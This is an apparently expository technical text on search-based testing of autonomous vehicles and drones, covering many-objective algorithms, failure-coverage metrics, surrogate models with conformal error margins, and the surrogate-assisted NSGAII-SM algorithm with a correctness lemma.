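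Many-objective algorithms for testing use a different rule, which came from unit testing, the testing of small pieces of code. A unit test suite should exercise every branch, meaning every outcome of every condition in the code. Panichella, Kifetew and Tonella, in *Reformulating Branch Coverage as a Many-Objective Optimization Problem*, made each branch a separate objective instead of adding all branches into one score. Their algorithm, MOSA, looks for a separate test for each branch and does not reward compromises between branches. It prefers the test that comes closest to each branch not yet covered, and fills any remaining places in the population by dominance. When a test covers a branch, MOSA stores the test permanently and stops searching for that branch.

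Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, adapted MOSA to a car with cruise control, traffic-sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking. An integration component settles conflicts between these functions, such as when cruise control accelerates to follow the car ahead while pedestrian protection brakes. The researchers searched for cases in which the component overrode the safer command and the car then broke a safety requirement. They set a separate search target for each combination of a branch in the component and one of five requirements.

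A target's score lies between 0 and 3 and falls in stages:

- Above 2, the run has not reached the branch.
- Between 1 and 2, it has reached the branch, but the component has not overridden the responsible function in an unsafe way.
- Between 0 and 1, an unsafe override has occurred, but the car still meets the requirement.
- At 0, the car has broken the requirement.

Within a stage, the score rescales a raw distance x to x/(x + 1), so a pedestrian four metres away contributes 0.8 and one a metre away contributes 0.5. The score combines several values into one number without anyone having to choose weights, because progress in a later stage cannot make up for an unfinished earlier stage.

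The algorithm, FITEST, starts with as many scenarios as there are targets and spreads them widely over the search space. In every round it keeps only the scenario closest to each target not yet reached. One scenario may be the closest to several targets, and FITEST drops a target once a scenario reaches it, so the population tends to shrink and each round needs fewer simulations. In a preliminary trial, MOSA with a fixed population of 50 took more than 24 hours for ten rounds. If the earlier example treated distance and time to collision as two targets, FITEST would keep a for distance and c for time, and discard d because it is closest to neither.

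Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran FITEST 20 times for 12 hours on each of two versions of the car's software. With the staged score, it found an average of 5.9 interaction failures on one version and 7.2 on the other. Without the override stage it found 2.1 and 2.8, and with branch coverage alone 0.4 and 1.8, even though every run covered all branches of the component. Engineers at the partner company examined four failures that the researchers had picked at random, confirmed that none had been known before, and worked out how to prevent them. The experiment compared scores but did not run FITEST against MOSA or NSGA-II, so it does not show how much the shrinking population contributes.

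*Automated Test Case Generation as a Many-Objective Optimisation Problem* (Kifetew and Tonella, 2018) describes a later refinement of MOSA that chooses its targets as the search proceeds. The refined version outperformed MOSA in 19% of the classes (units of code) tested, with 8% more coverage on average. That evidence comes from ordinary code, where running a test takes far less computation than running a driving simulation.

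### Failures that the front leaves out

NSGA-II searches for the best front, but a tester often wants to know where all the failures are. Suppose the oracle in the six-scenario example fails every run with a distance below 3.5 metres and a time to collision below 3 seconds. Then b, d and f are failures, but the new archive a, c, d contains only d.

Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, argue that this is a general problem. An oracle like the one above defines an area in the plane of distance and time, but a Pareto front for two objectives is at most a line. In a search space with three parameters, the failing scenarios usually fill a volume, while those on the front form at most a surface. Even a perfect front would therefore represent the failures poorly.

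The argument is limited to the final front, but a search simulates many other scenarios before reaching it, and a tester can record every failure among them. Sorokin and colleagues counted the failures from all rounds, so their experiment is stronger evidence than the argument.

Their main test case was an industrial valet-parking system in PreScan, with the same three parameters as the parking study of Nejati and colleagues. One fitness function measured the distance to the pedestrian and the other the car's speed at the closest point. The researchers first simulated a grid of 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 scenarios to locate the failures. Under three definitions of failure, from loose to strict, 3.6%, 0.6% and 0.4% of the scenarios failed.

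Then they measured how well each algorithm's failures covered the known ones:

CID(A, Z) = (1/|Z|) · Σ d(z, A), summed over all z in Z.

Here Z is the set of failures on the grid, A is the set that the algorithm found, and d(z, A) is the distance in the search space from z to the nearest member of A. A lower Coverage Inverted Distance (CID) is better. Generational distance is instead measured from the scenarios found to those in Z, so a search that finds only one small part of Z can still score well. Each failure that such a search misses raises its CID. In the researchers' illustration with two separate failure regions, covering both gives a CID of 0.084, finding a handful of points in each gives 0.163, and covering one well but missing the other gives 0.237.

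They compared NSGA-II with random search and with OMOPSO, an algorithm that moves a swarm of candidate scenarios through the search space. They also tested a version of NSGA-II with added diversity. Each algorithm ran ten times, and NSGA-II and random search had 2,000 simulations per run.

| Definition of failure | Random search | NSGA-II | NSGA-II with diversity | OMOPSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.073 | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.106 |
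| Medium | 0.171 | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.326 |
| Strict | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.451 |

Random search had the best average every time. Its lead over plain NSGA-II was statistically significant under the loose and medium definitions but not under the strict one. On a second system, a handwritten-digit classifier, random search was significantly better than all three alternatives under every definition.

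NSGA-II still found more failures than random search. In one run under the loose definition, it found 429 and random search found 89, but the NSGA-II failures were clustered together while the random search failures were spread across the failing region. NSGA-II also found its first failure sooner, after an average of 1.5, 4.5 and 3.4 rounds under the three definitions, compared with 5, 7 and 10 for random search.

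These results come from a space with only three parameters and a budget of 2,000 runs. The gap between NSGA-II and random search narrowed as failures became rarer. The CID of NSGA-II was about 3.2 times that of random search under the loose definition and 1.6 times under the strict one. With 75 runs, as in the PeVi study, random search would find about three failures if 3.6% of scenarios failed, and most likely none if 0.4% did. The comparison is hard to repeat in larger spaces because the reference grid grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Sorokin and colleagues say that CID is meant for developing algorithms, not everyday testing.

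Earlier evidence on test diversity is also mixed. Sorokin and colleagues cite a lane-keeping study in which random search produced more diverse tests than NSGA-II, and a pedestrian-detection study in which a genetic algorithm produced more diverse tests than random search.

### Rewarding difference

One response is to make variety an objective. The diversified NSGA-II in the parking experiment borrows two mechanisms from the road generator DeepJanus. An extra fitness function rewards scenarios that are far from those found earlier, and new random scenarios replace the most dominated ones in each round. Averaged over both test cases, these changes closed 52.1% of the gap to random search. The diversified version never beat random search, although the remaining difference was not statistically significant under the medium and strict parking definitions.

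Diversity can also be measured by how the vehicles behave. Cavaleri and colleagues test several self-driving cars together and reward scenarios whose interactions change the cars' paths in new ways. Their other two objectives favour frequent interactions and as few cars as possible.

Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, extended INDAGO, a tool that searches for failures of trained agents by maximising a predicted probability of failure. Their version treats that probability and the difference from earlier selections as two objectives. They simulated the selected scenarios and counted distinct failures by grouping the failing runs by how the agent moved. Over 50 runs, the median number of distinct failures rose from 5 to 7 for a parking agent and from 3 to 5.5 for a self-driving car, but stayed at 1 for a walking humanoid robot. The parking agent's total number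 of failures fell from 14.5 to 10. They compared their tool only with INDAGO, so their results do not show whether it would cover failures better than random search.

Better predictions do not necessarily lead to more kinds of failure. *DreamTest* (2026) describes a predictor that was more accurate than its rivals and generally led to more kinds of failure, with 50 simulations each. The exception was a genetic search on a simulated car, where less accurate predictors led to more. A plausible explanation is that accurate predictions kept the search in a dense region of known failures, while the errors of the weaker predictors let it drift away and find others.

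## Building a surrogate and estimating its error

With a surrogate model, a search can avoid some of the simulations that NSGA-II runs on scenarios it later discards. Each prediction takes a fraction of a second, so the search can evaluate thousands of scenarios with the surrogate and simulate only a few. How useful this is depends on the size of the prediction errors and on whether the tester has a realistic estimate of them.

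### From simulation runs to a model

To build a surrogate, a tester chooses training scenarios, simulates them and fits a model to the results. The tester then checks the model on runs that were not used to fit it, and uses the errors on those runs to set a margin of error for later predictions.

Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023), in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, follow this recipe for systems such as an aircraft autopilot. They spend half of the initial runs on random scenarios. If few of these fail, they look for more failures by placing new scenarios on the line between two similar failing ones. They simulate each new scenario, whereas the standard version of this technique would label it a failure without running it. They do this because their surrogate needs a fitness value and a scenario between two failures can still pass.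 They fit the model to 80% of the runs and measure its error on the other 20%.

A surrogate can cover the whole search space or only a small region around a promising scenario, and it can stay fixed or improve as the search adds runs. Nejati and colleagues classified 14 papers on surrogate-assisted testing and found none in which a learned surrogate stayed fixed after its first training.

### Predicting a fitness value or a verdict

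Most surrogates in that survey predict fitness values, such as the smallest distance to a pedestrian. The tester can compare such a prediction directly with the failure threshold. (Other surrogates predict a sequence of values over time, and some, as in *DreamTest*, imitate the whole run.)

A surrogate can also predict directly whether a test will pass or fail. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, took this approach in INDAGO, the tool that Bartlett and colleagues later extended. INDAGO trains a classifier to predict the probability of failure from logs of the agent's own training. These logs already contain thousands of passes and failures, so the classifier needs no extra simulations. INDAGO found 50% more failures than the best earlier techniques. But the logs describe the agent as it was during training. Its early failures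 happened almost everywhere and have little to do with the finished agent's weaknesses, so testers usually discard the early logs.

A pass/fail verdict does not show how close a pass came to failing, so the classifier has to infer from neighbouring failures which passes are the most dangerous. But it doesn't have to learn exact distances, which are hard to predict because, as Sorokin and colleagues point out, the driving software and its surroundings keep affecting each other during a run. If the software recognises a pedestrian from one angle but not from a slightly different one, the smallest distance to the pedestrian can drop from several metres to zero between two neighbouring scenarios, and a smooth model will predict something in between for both.

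### Types of model

The earlier example of a car that doesn't brake is useful for comparing models because the right answer is easy to calculate. The pedestrian starts three metres to the side and walks at v metres per second, so when the car arrives after 2.16 seconds, the pedestrian is |3 − 2.16v| metres from its centreline. Suppose a tester has run only three walking speeds, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 m/s, and got distances of 1.92, 0.24 and 2.40 metres.

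Polynomial regression fits a curve such as ŷ = a + bv + cv². For these three runs the curve is

ŷ = 4.20 − 5.52v + 1.92v².

A second-degree polynomial in n parameters has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 coefficients, which is 10 for three parameters and 66 for ten. The tester needs at least that many runs to fit it. Ul Haq and colleagues note that a few outliers can badly distort the fit.

A radial basis function network adds up bumps, each centred on a point in the search space:

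ŷ(x) = c + Σ wⱼ · exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖²/2ℓ²).

Here xⱼ is the centre of a bump, wⱼ is its weight, and ℓ sets its width. Adding a run mostly changes nearby predictions, whereas when fitting a polynomial it shifts the whole curve.

Kriging, also known as Gaussian process regression, treats the unknown function as random and assumes that similar scenarios have similar results. It gives a mean and a variance for every scenario:

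μ(x) = m + kᵀK⁻¹(y − m)

σ²(x) = s² − kᵀK⁻¹k.

The vector y contains the simulated results, and m is the model's prediction before it is fitted to any data. K contains the assumed covariance between every pair of simulated scenarios, and k contains the covariance between each of them and the new scenario x. The standard deviation σ is zero at scenarios the tester has already run and rises to s far from all of them. If repeated runs of the same scenario give different results, the tester adds a noise term to K. Inverting K takes time that grows with the cube of the number of runs, so ten times as many runs take about a thousand times as long.

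The table compares the polynomial with Kriging at two speeds that the tester has not run. For Kriging, m is the average of the three results, s is 1 m, ℓ is 1 m/s, and the covariance has the same bell shape as the bumps above. The margin is one standard deviation.

| Walking speed | True distance | Polynomial | Kriging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.84 m | 0.60 m | 0.72 ± 0.13 m |
| 3.5 m/s | 4.56 m | 8.40 m | 3.12 ± 0.72 m |

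Both models do reasonably well between the training runs. Beyond them, the polynomial keeps rising and predicts nearly twice the true distance. Kriging's prediction is closer and its margin widens, but the true value is still two standard deviations from it. The margin depends on the assumed values of s and ℓ, which testers normally estimate from the same few runs.

Two common measures summarise such errors. The mean absolute error is the average size of the error, (1/n) · Σ|yᵢ − ŷᵢ|. For the two speeds in the table it is 2.04 metres for the polynomial and 0.78 for Kriging. R² compares the model with one that always predicts the average ȳ of the held-out results:

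R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)².

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average scores 0. Kriging scores 0.70 here, and the polynomial scores −1.14, which is worse than always predicting the average.

A neural network passes the scenario's parameters through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and, in the most common design, replaces negative results with zero. With enough units, a network can represent sharp bends that a second-degree polynomial cannot, but it usually needs many more simulation runs to train and gives no error estimate of its own.

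Decision trees split the search space into boxes and predict one value for each. A regression tree, or a random forest that averages many of them, can never predict a smaller distance than the smallest one in its training data. It therefore cannot guide the search toward a worse failure just beyond the worst one already found.

### Combining models

No type of model is best on every problem. Ul Haq and colleagues describe an ensemble, which takes a weighted average of k models. If eᵢ is the error of model i, its weight is

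wᵢ = (Σeⱼ − eᵢ) / ((k − 1) · Σeⱼ).

If three models have errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 metres, their weights are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. If they predict distances of 1.8, 2.1 and 3.0 metres, the ensemble predicts about 2.2 metres.

The formula is conservative, since even a perfect model gets a weight of at most 1/(k − 1), or one half when there are three models. It can still give poor weights if the errors are measured on the training runs. Kriging without a noise term passes exactly through every training run, so its error would be zero and it would get the maximum weight however badly it predicted new scenarios. Measuring errors on held-out runs avoids this.

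An ensemble also gives an uncertainty estimate, the largest difference between any two of its members' predictions:

δ(x) = max |ŷᵢ(x) − ŷⱼ(x)|.

In the walking-speed example, the polynomial and Kriging predictions differ by 0.12 metres at 1.0 m/s and by 5.28 metres at 3.5 m/s, so the disagreement correctly marks the second prediction as unreliable. Agreement is weaker evidence that a prediction is reliable, because all the models are fitted to the same runs. If no run includes a pedestrian whom the camera fails to recognise, the models may all predict a safe distance.

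Jodat and colleagues train seven types of surrogate, including Kriging, random forests and a neural network, and use the one with the lowest held-out error instead of an average. After each new simulation, they retrain all seven and choose again. They compared this method with using each type alone on 12 requirements for aerospace control models. On average, 1.43% of the method's pass and fail labels were wrong, compared with 1.99% for the best single type. Each control model runs in under a second. The same comparison on their slowest system, a network traffic controller, would have taken over a year.

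### Reading a margin off the errors

Jodat and colleagues use the mean absolute error as the margin. If the error is 2, a prediction of 8 becomes the interval from 6 to 10, and a prediction of −1 becomes −3 to 1. They count negative values as failures, so the first scenario passes anywhere in its interval, while the second could pass or fail. (A search can use this to skip some runs.)

The mean absolute error is a small margin. If the errors follow a normal distribution, only about 58% of true values lie within it.

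A better method is to choose how often the interval should contain the true value, say 90%, and read the margin off the held-out errors. This is the simplest form of conformal prediction, which Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, apply to simulated aircraft, cars and medical devices:

1. Split the simulated runs at random into two halves and fit the surrogate to one of them.
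2. Compute the absolute error |y − ŷ| for each of the n runs in the other half.
3. Sort these errors and take the k-th smallest, where k = (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. This error is the margin d.
4. For a new scenario, report the interval from ŷ − d to ŷ + d.

With 19 held-out runs, k is 18, so the margin is the second-largest error. The method works because a new scenario's error is equally likely to rank anywhere among all 20 errors, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the margin. This requires no assumption about the type of model or the distribution of the errors. A less accurate model gets a wider interval, but the interval still contains the true value at least 90% of the time. In the experiments of Fan and colleagues, Kriging had the smallest errors and so the narrowest intervals.

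The 90% is an average over all the sets of held-out runs that the tester might have drawn. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a single set can differ from this average. The interval's true coverage, meaning the share of new scenarios it covers, follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. With 19 held-out runs, there is a 42% chance that the true coverage is below 90%, and an 8% chance that it is below 80%. With 1,000 runs, it typically stays within about one percentage point of 90%. Because simulations are slow, testers often have closer to 19 runs than 1,000. The paper therefore proposes a guarantee for the coverage of one particular surrogate instead of the average. For example, a tester with 19 runs could use the largest error as the margin, which lowers the chance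 of falling short of 90% from 42% to 14%.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all scenarios. If failures occupy 2% of the search space, a margin could be too small for every failure and still be large enough 90% of the time. A tester can calculate a separate margin for each region, but a 90% margin needs at least nine held-out runs in that region. Random sampling would take about 450 held-out runs to put nine in a region that covers 2% of the space.

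### Why the margin weakens during a search

The ranking argument works only if new scenarios come from the same distribution as the held-out runs. A search breaks this condition by design, because it selects scenarios with the most extreme predictions.

This matters partly because search algorithms favour scenarios where the surrogate overestimates the danger. Suppose 1,000 candidate scenarios all have a true smallest distance of three metres, and the surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of half a metre. The lowest of the 1,000 predictions will be about 1.4 metres. A search for distances below 1.5 metres would select this scenario, although it is no more dangerous than the rest. The surrogate's average error on random scenarios would not reveal this problem.

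If the surrogate predicts a gap of four metres for a scenario in which the car would hit the pedestrian, the search never simulates that scenario and misses the failure.

A search also moves into regions with few training runs. Scenarios with a very fast pedestrian and a very short trigger distance are rare in a random sample but common in the later rounds of a search. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022) argues that this shift gets worse the harder an algorithm optimises.

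In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) study the same difficulty in protein design, where a model trained on laboratory measurements proposes new proteins that should outperform any in the data. They call it feedback covariate shift, in which the relation between input and result stays the same but the model's predictions determine which inputs come next.

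Their remedy is to give each known error a weight

v(x) = p_search(x) / p_train(x),

the likelihood that the search would pick scenario x divided by the likelihood that it would appear in the training sample. If the search is eight times as likely as the training sample to pick a certain scenario, the error measured there counts eight times as much. The margin then comes from the weighted errors. For scenarios far from the training data, the known errors carry little weight and the interval becomes very wide. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends the weighting idea further.

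The difficulty is finding p_search. Some protein-design methods draw from a distribution whose formula the designer has written down, but a genetic algorithm has no such formula. Fannjiang and colleagues suggest estimating the distribution by running the selection procedure many times, which is feasible if the procedure uses only the surrogate. If the search also simulates scenarios, each repetition would require as much simulation as the test itself. A simpler check is to simulate random samples of the scenarios the search selected and those it rejected, and to calculate the surrogate's error on each group. This shows how well the surrogate works where the search has used it, but a small sample of rejected scenarios can easily miss rare failures.

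### Accuracy when failures are rare

If 2% of scenarios fail, a surrogate that always predicts a pass is 98% accurate but finds no failures. Testers therefore need to measure precision and recall. Precision is the share of predicted failures that really fail, and when it is low, testers waste simulations on scenarios that pass. Recall is the share of real failures that the surrogate predicts.

In the bachelor's thesis *XGBoost as a Surrogate Model for Testing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Ramai (2025) compared an XGBoost classifier with Biagiola and Tonella's neural network classifier on the parking agent they had tested. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The data came from 8,790 runs in the agent's training logs.

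| Measure | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.944 | 0.788 |
| Precision | 0.441 | 0.099 |
| Recall | 0.525 | 0.424 |

Ramai reports that about 2% of scenarios were failures, but these scores are consistent with each other only if the share was nearly 5% in the test data. At 5%, 1,000 test scenarios would contain about 49 failures. XGBoost would flag 58 scenarios, including 26 of the failures, and miss the other 23. Always predicting a pass would be about 95% accurate, slightly better than XGBoost.

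Ramai then used each classifier to guide a genetic search that chose 50 scenarios for simulation. The search found an average of 17.7 failures with XGBoost and 15.0 with the neural network. XGBoost had more than four times the neural network's precision on held-out data but found only 18% more failures, which suggests that held-out scores are a poor predictor of how well a surrogate will guide a search. The failures found with XGBoost were more varied, however, falling into 83% of the groups of similar failing scenarios, compared with 43% for the neural network. Ramai had tuned XGBoost much more thoroughly, so the comparison is weak evidence about which type of model is better in general.

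Precision and recall also depend on the threshold at which a predicted probability counts as a failure. A low threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for every threshold, and the area under it summarises the curve in one number. Average precision is a common way to calculate this area. Scenarios are ranked from highest to lowest predicted probability of failure, and the precision is averaged over the positions of the real failures. If two out of ten scenarios fail and the surrogate ranks them first and fourth, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average is 0.75. A random ranking scores roughly the share of failures, so 0.3 would be poor if a quarter of all scenarios failed but very good if 1% did.

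In one setting, *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) reports a recall of 0.98, a precision of 0.033 and an average precision of 0.129. The surrogate catches nearly every failure, but only about one in 30 of the scenarios it flags is an actual failure.

Surrogates that predict fitness values have the same problem, because safe scenarios dominate the mean absolute error and R². If a surrogate is wrong by 0.27 metres on the 98% of scenarios that pass and by two metres on the 2% that fail, its mean absolute error is only 0.30 metres. Testers should calculate the error separately for runs near or below the failure threshold.

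### One surrogate for several drone missions

A surrogate for one flight route is of limited use if every new route needs thousands of new training runs. In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) tried to reuse one surrogate on several routes. They tested PX4-Avoidance, software that steers a drone around obstacles using its cameras. Each scenario places two box-shaped obstacles in a 70 by 40 metre area. Each obstacle has five numbers (width, height, two centre coordinates and rotation), so the search space has ten dimensions. A test counts as critical if the drone comes within 1.5 metres of an obstacle.

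The researchers simulated 2,716 layouts of two obstacles for a reference mission, a single straight flight through the middle of the area. To avoid many near-identical layouts, they first drew a random combination of categories, such as how far an obstacle reaches into the flight path and how wide the gap between the obstacles is, and then drew exact values within those categories. They trained a neural network on 80% of the runs to predict the smallest clearance. One part of the network processes each obstacle, and a final part combines the two results. On the remaining 20%, the root mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight, was 0.50 metres. The researchers had also used these runs to choose the network's design, so the true error is probably a little higher.

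Other missions have several legs in different directions. For each mission, the method picks the leg with the most room for obstacles around it, then shifts and rotates the map so that this leg lies on the reference flight path. If c is the middle of the leg and R(φ) is the rotation that turns its direction to match the reference path, an obstacle at x moves to

x′ = R(φ)(x − c).

Suppose the leg runs east and the reference path runs north. An obstacle five metres east and three metres north of the middle of the leg is five metres ahead and three metres to the left of a drone at that point. A quarter turn to the left moves the obstacle to five metres north and three metres west, which is still five metres ahead and three metres to the left. The surrogate can therefore treat the rotated layout as a layout for the reference mission.

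The method finds critical tests by randomly generating many layouts in the reference frame and keeping those with the smallest predicted clearance. It then swaps in other layouts with a predicted clearance below 1.5 metres to make the set more varied, rotates the layouts back to the real mission, and simulates them.

Across three competition missions, 375 of 900 guided simulations were critical, a hit rate of 42%. The random generator had produced 265 critical tests in 2,716 runs on the reference mission, or about 10%. Those runs were used to train the surrogate. Including them, the method used 3,616 simulations to find 375 critical tests on the three missions, which is again about 10%. If the random generator also reached 10% on those missions, the method would overtake it after about 830 guided simulations, so nearly all of the benefit would come from further missions and would depend on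 how well the surrogate transfers to them.

| Mission | Passes through the obstacle area | Prediction error | Critical tests in 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (held-out runs) | 1 | 0.50 m | – |
| CS4 | 1 | 0.71 m | 147 |
| CS2 | 2 | 1.35 m | 102 |
| CS5 | 3 | 1.46 m | 126 |

On CS2 and CS5, the error is nearly as large as the 1.5-metre threshold. Shrinah and colleagues attribute this to the extra passes through the obstacle area. The surrogate learned from a drone that flies past the obstacles once, but on CS5 the drone can meet them on three legs. Its speed, heading and controller state when it enters a leg can also differ from the reference flight, and the rotation does not correct for these differences.

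The extra passes probably explain only part of the error. They give the drone more chances to come close to an obstacle, which can explain clearances smaller than predicted. In 452 of the 900 simulations, however, the method had picked a layout for its small predicted clearance and the drone stayed at least 1.5 metres away. Another 73 runs exceeded the time limit. Picking the layouts with the lowest predictions would produce clearances larger than predicted even on the reference mission. Shrinah and colleagues measured the errors only on layouts that the surrogate had helped to choose, so their results do not separate the effect of the new mission from the effect of the selection. Simulating a few hundred random layouts on each mission would separate the two.

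The reuse also seems to have limited the kinds of failure the method found. Shrinah and colleagues compared their tests with those of three tools from the 2026 competition. Their obstacle layouts were the most varied on all three missions, but the resulting flight paths ranked third in variety on one mission and last on the other two. They suspect that the generator caused this. It had to keep obstacles within a zone around the chosen leg so that the surrogate's training data still applied, and it mostly produced small obstacles that the drone could pass by changing course only slightly.

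## Skipping simulations whose result cannot matter

In the six-scenario example, NSGA-II simulated scenario e, although even a rough prediction would have ruled it out. This suggests a cautious way to use a surrogate, in which the search skips a simulation only if no result within the prediction's margin of error could change which scenarios it keeps.

### One objective

*MiL Testing of Highly Configurable Continuous Controllers* (Matinnejad, Nejati and colleagues, 2014) applied this idea to software that positions a flap in a car's supercharger, the compressor that raises the engine's air pressure. In MiL (model-in-the-loop) testing, both the controller and the hardware it controls are computer models. A scenario consists of eight numbers: the flap's starting and target positions and six controller settings. The search looks, for example, for the scenario with the largest overshoot, how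 far the flap travels past its target.

The algorithm is a hill climb. It changes the most extreme scenario found so far by small random amounts and moves to the new scenario if that one is more extreme still. Before each simulation, a surrogate predicts the new value ŷ with a margin ε, and the algorithm runs the simulation only if

highest value so far < ŷ + ε.

Suppose the largest overshoot so far is 22%. If the surrogate predicts 19 ± 2%, the algorithm skips the simulation, because even 21% would be below the current maximum. If the prediction is 21 ± 2%, the algorithm runs the simulation and refits the surrogate to include the result. It also runs the simulation if the prediction is 26 ± 2%. The overshoot would almost certainly be larger than 22%, but later comparisons need its true value.

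Matinnejad and colleagues ran the search 30 times for 3,000 seconds, with and without a surrogate, on each of three requirements. One simulation took about 31 seconds, so the plain search could complete fewer than a hundred. The results depended on the quality of the surrogate:

- For response time, the search with a surrogate found its highest values within 300 seconds. The plain search needed about 2,500 seconds to match them.
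- For overshoot, the median with a surrogate was 23.4%, compared with 22.3% without. The plain search was still at about 22.3% after 5,000 seconds.
- For stability, there was no noticeable difference. The surrogate's predictions were off by about 17% on average, compared with less than 3% for the other two requirements. The margins were therefore wide, and the algorithm ran nearly every simulation.

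The stability result shows that if the rule's margin is realistic, a poor surrogate saves little time but does not make the search miss much.

### Several objectives

With several objectives there is no single highest value to beat. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues adapted the rule to NSGA-II in 2016 and called the result NSGAII-SM, for "surrogate model". Each fitness function has its own surrogate. Because the search minimises every objective, a scenario p with predictions F̂ᵢ(p) and margins εᵢ(p) has

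- optimistic values F̂ᵢ(p) − εᵢ(p)
- pessimistic values F̂ᵢ(p) + εᵢ(p).

Each round then works as follows:

1. Predict the fitness values of the new scenarios and pool them with the old archive.
2. Rank the pool twice, once with the optimistic values and once with the pessimistic ones. Scenarios that the search has already simulated keep their true values in both rankings.
3. Look at the scenario that leads the optimistic ranking. If the search has already simulated it, move it to the new archive and look at the next one.
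4. If the leader has only predicted values, simulate the candidate that ranks best on pessimistic values. Replace its predictions with the true values, rank everything again and return to step 3.
5. Stop when the archive is full, and discard the remaining candidates without simulating them.

In the six-scenario example, the archive holds a (1 m, 4 s), b (2 m, 2 s) and c (4 m, 1 s). Suppose the surrogate makes these predictions for the new scenarios, with a margin of 0.5 on each value:

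| Scenario | Predicted | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 1.5 m, 1.5 s | 1 m, 1 s | 2 m, 2 s |
| e | 5 m, 5 s | 4.5 m, 4.5 s | 5.5 m, 5.5 s |
| f | 3 m, 3 s | 2.5 m, 2.5 s | 3.5 m, 3.5 s |

Scenario d dominates every other scenario on its optimistic values, so it leads the optimistic ranking. Its values are only predicted, so the algorithm turns to the pessimistic ranking, where d is also the best of the three candidates. The algorithm simulates d and gets the true values, 1.6 m and 1.7 s. In the new optimistic ranking, a, c and d form the first front. The algorithm has already simulated all three, so they fill the archive, and it never simulates e or f. It reached this archive with one simulation, while NSGA-II used three.

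The archive contains only simulated scenarios, so a wrong prediction cannot add a spurious failure to it. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues contrast this with earlier combinations of surrogates and multi-objective search, which chose the best candidates from predictions alone. The first round saves no simulations, because the old archive is empty and every new scenario is needed to fill the new one.

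If all scenarios have the same margins, as here, the pessimistic and optimistic values give the candidates the same dominance order. The choice in step 4 matters when some predictions are less certain than others. Suppose a search has one objective and one place in the archive, which holds a scenario with a distance of 3 metres. Candidate x has a predicted distance of 2 ± 1.5 metres, and candidate y has 2.2 ± 0.3 metres. Candidate x has the better optimistic value, 0.5 metres, but y has the better pessimistic value, so the algorithm simulates y first. If y's true distance is within its margin, x could still beat it, so the algorithm has to simulate x as well. If it had started with x and found a distance of 1 metre, it could have skipped y.

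*Bayesian multi-objective optimization for stochastic simulators* (2022) describes a different rule, Pareto Active Learning, which uses optimistic and pessimistic values to classify each candidate as Pareto-optimal, dominated or undecided. It next simulates the candidate with the largest gap between these values, among those it has not ruled out. In this example, that would be x.

### The lemma

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues prove that, under one condition, skipping runs does not change the archive. Their lemma concerns the step where the algorithm moves a scenario s to the archive.

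**Lemma.** Suppose that s leads the optimistic ranking and the search has already simulated it. Suppose also that no unsimulated scenario p is better than its optimistic prediction on any objective, so that

F̂ᵢ(p) − εᵢ(p) ≤ Fᵢ(p) for every i.

Then s also leads the ranking based on true values, which is the one NSGA-II uses.

**Proof.** Simulated scenarios have the same values in both rankings, so only an unsimulated scenario could overtake s. Suppose an unsimulated scenario p truly dominates s. Then Fᵢ(p) ≤ Fᵢ(s) for every objective and Fᵢ(p) < Fᵢ(s) for at least one. The optimistic values of p are no higher than its true values, so they dominate s too. This contradicts the first assumption, that s leads the optimistic ranking.

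The same argument applies to each remaining place in the archive until it is full. Given the same new scenarios, the two algorithms should therefore keep the same ones, and NSGAII-SM never needs more simulations than NSGA-II in a round. The condition concerns only the optimistic predictions, because a scenario that turns out worse than its pessimistic prediction may require extra simulations but cannot change the archive.

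### When the condition fails

Suppose that f is truly at 0.5 metres and 0.8 seconds, although the surrogate predicts 3 metres and 3 seconds. This could happen if, for example, the camera fails to recognise the pedestrian in f but recognised them in all the similar training runs. Now f dominates every other scenario in the pool, so NSGA-II would simulate it and keep f, a and c. NSGAII-SM still uses optimistic values of 2.5 metres and 2.5 seconds for f, so it simulates d, fills the archive with a, c and d, and discards f, the most dangerous scenario, without simulating it. The search then cannot use f as a parent in the next round, and there is no sign of the error in the results.

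The search can miss failures even when every prediction is within its margin. In the original example, the true values for f are 3.1 metres and 2.8 seconds, so f is a failure under the earlier oracle (below 3.5 metres and below 3 seconds), although it does not belong in the archive. NSGA-II simulates f, so a tester can record the failure, but NSGAII-SM skips that simulation and misses it. The lemma guarantees that both algorithms produce the same archive, but not that they find the same failures.

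### How often the condition holds

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues chose margins that should contain the true value 95% of the time. If errors are equally likely on both sides, the true value is below the optimistic prediction 2.5% of the time. They conclude that NSGAII-SM behaves like NSGA-II in a given round with 97.5% probability.

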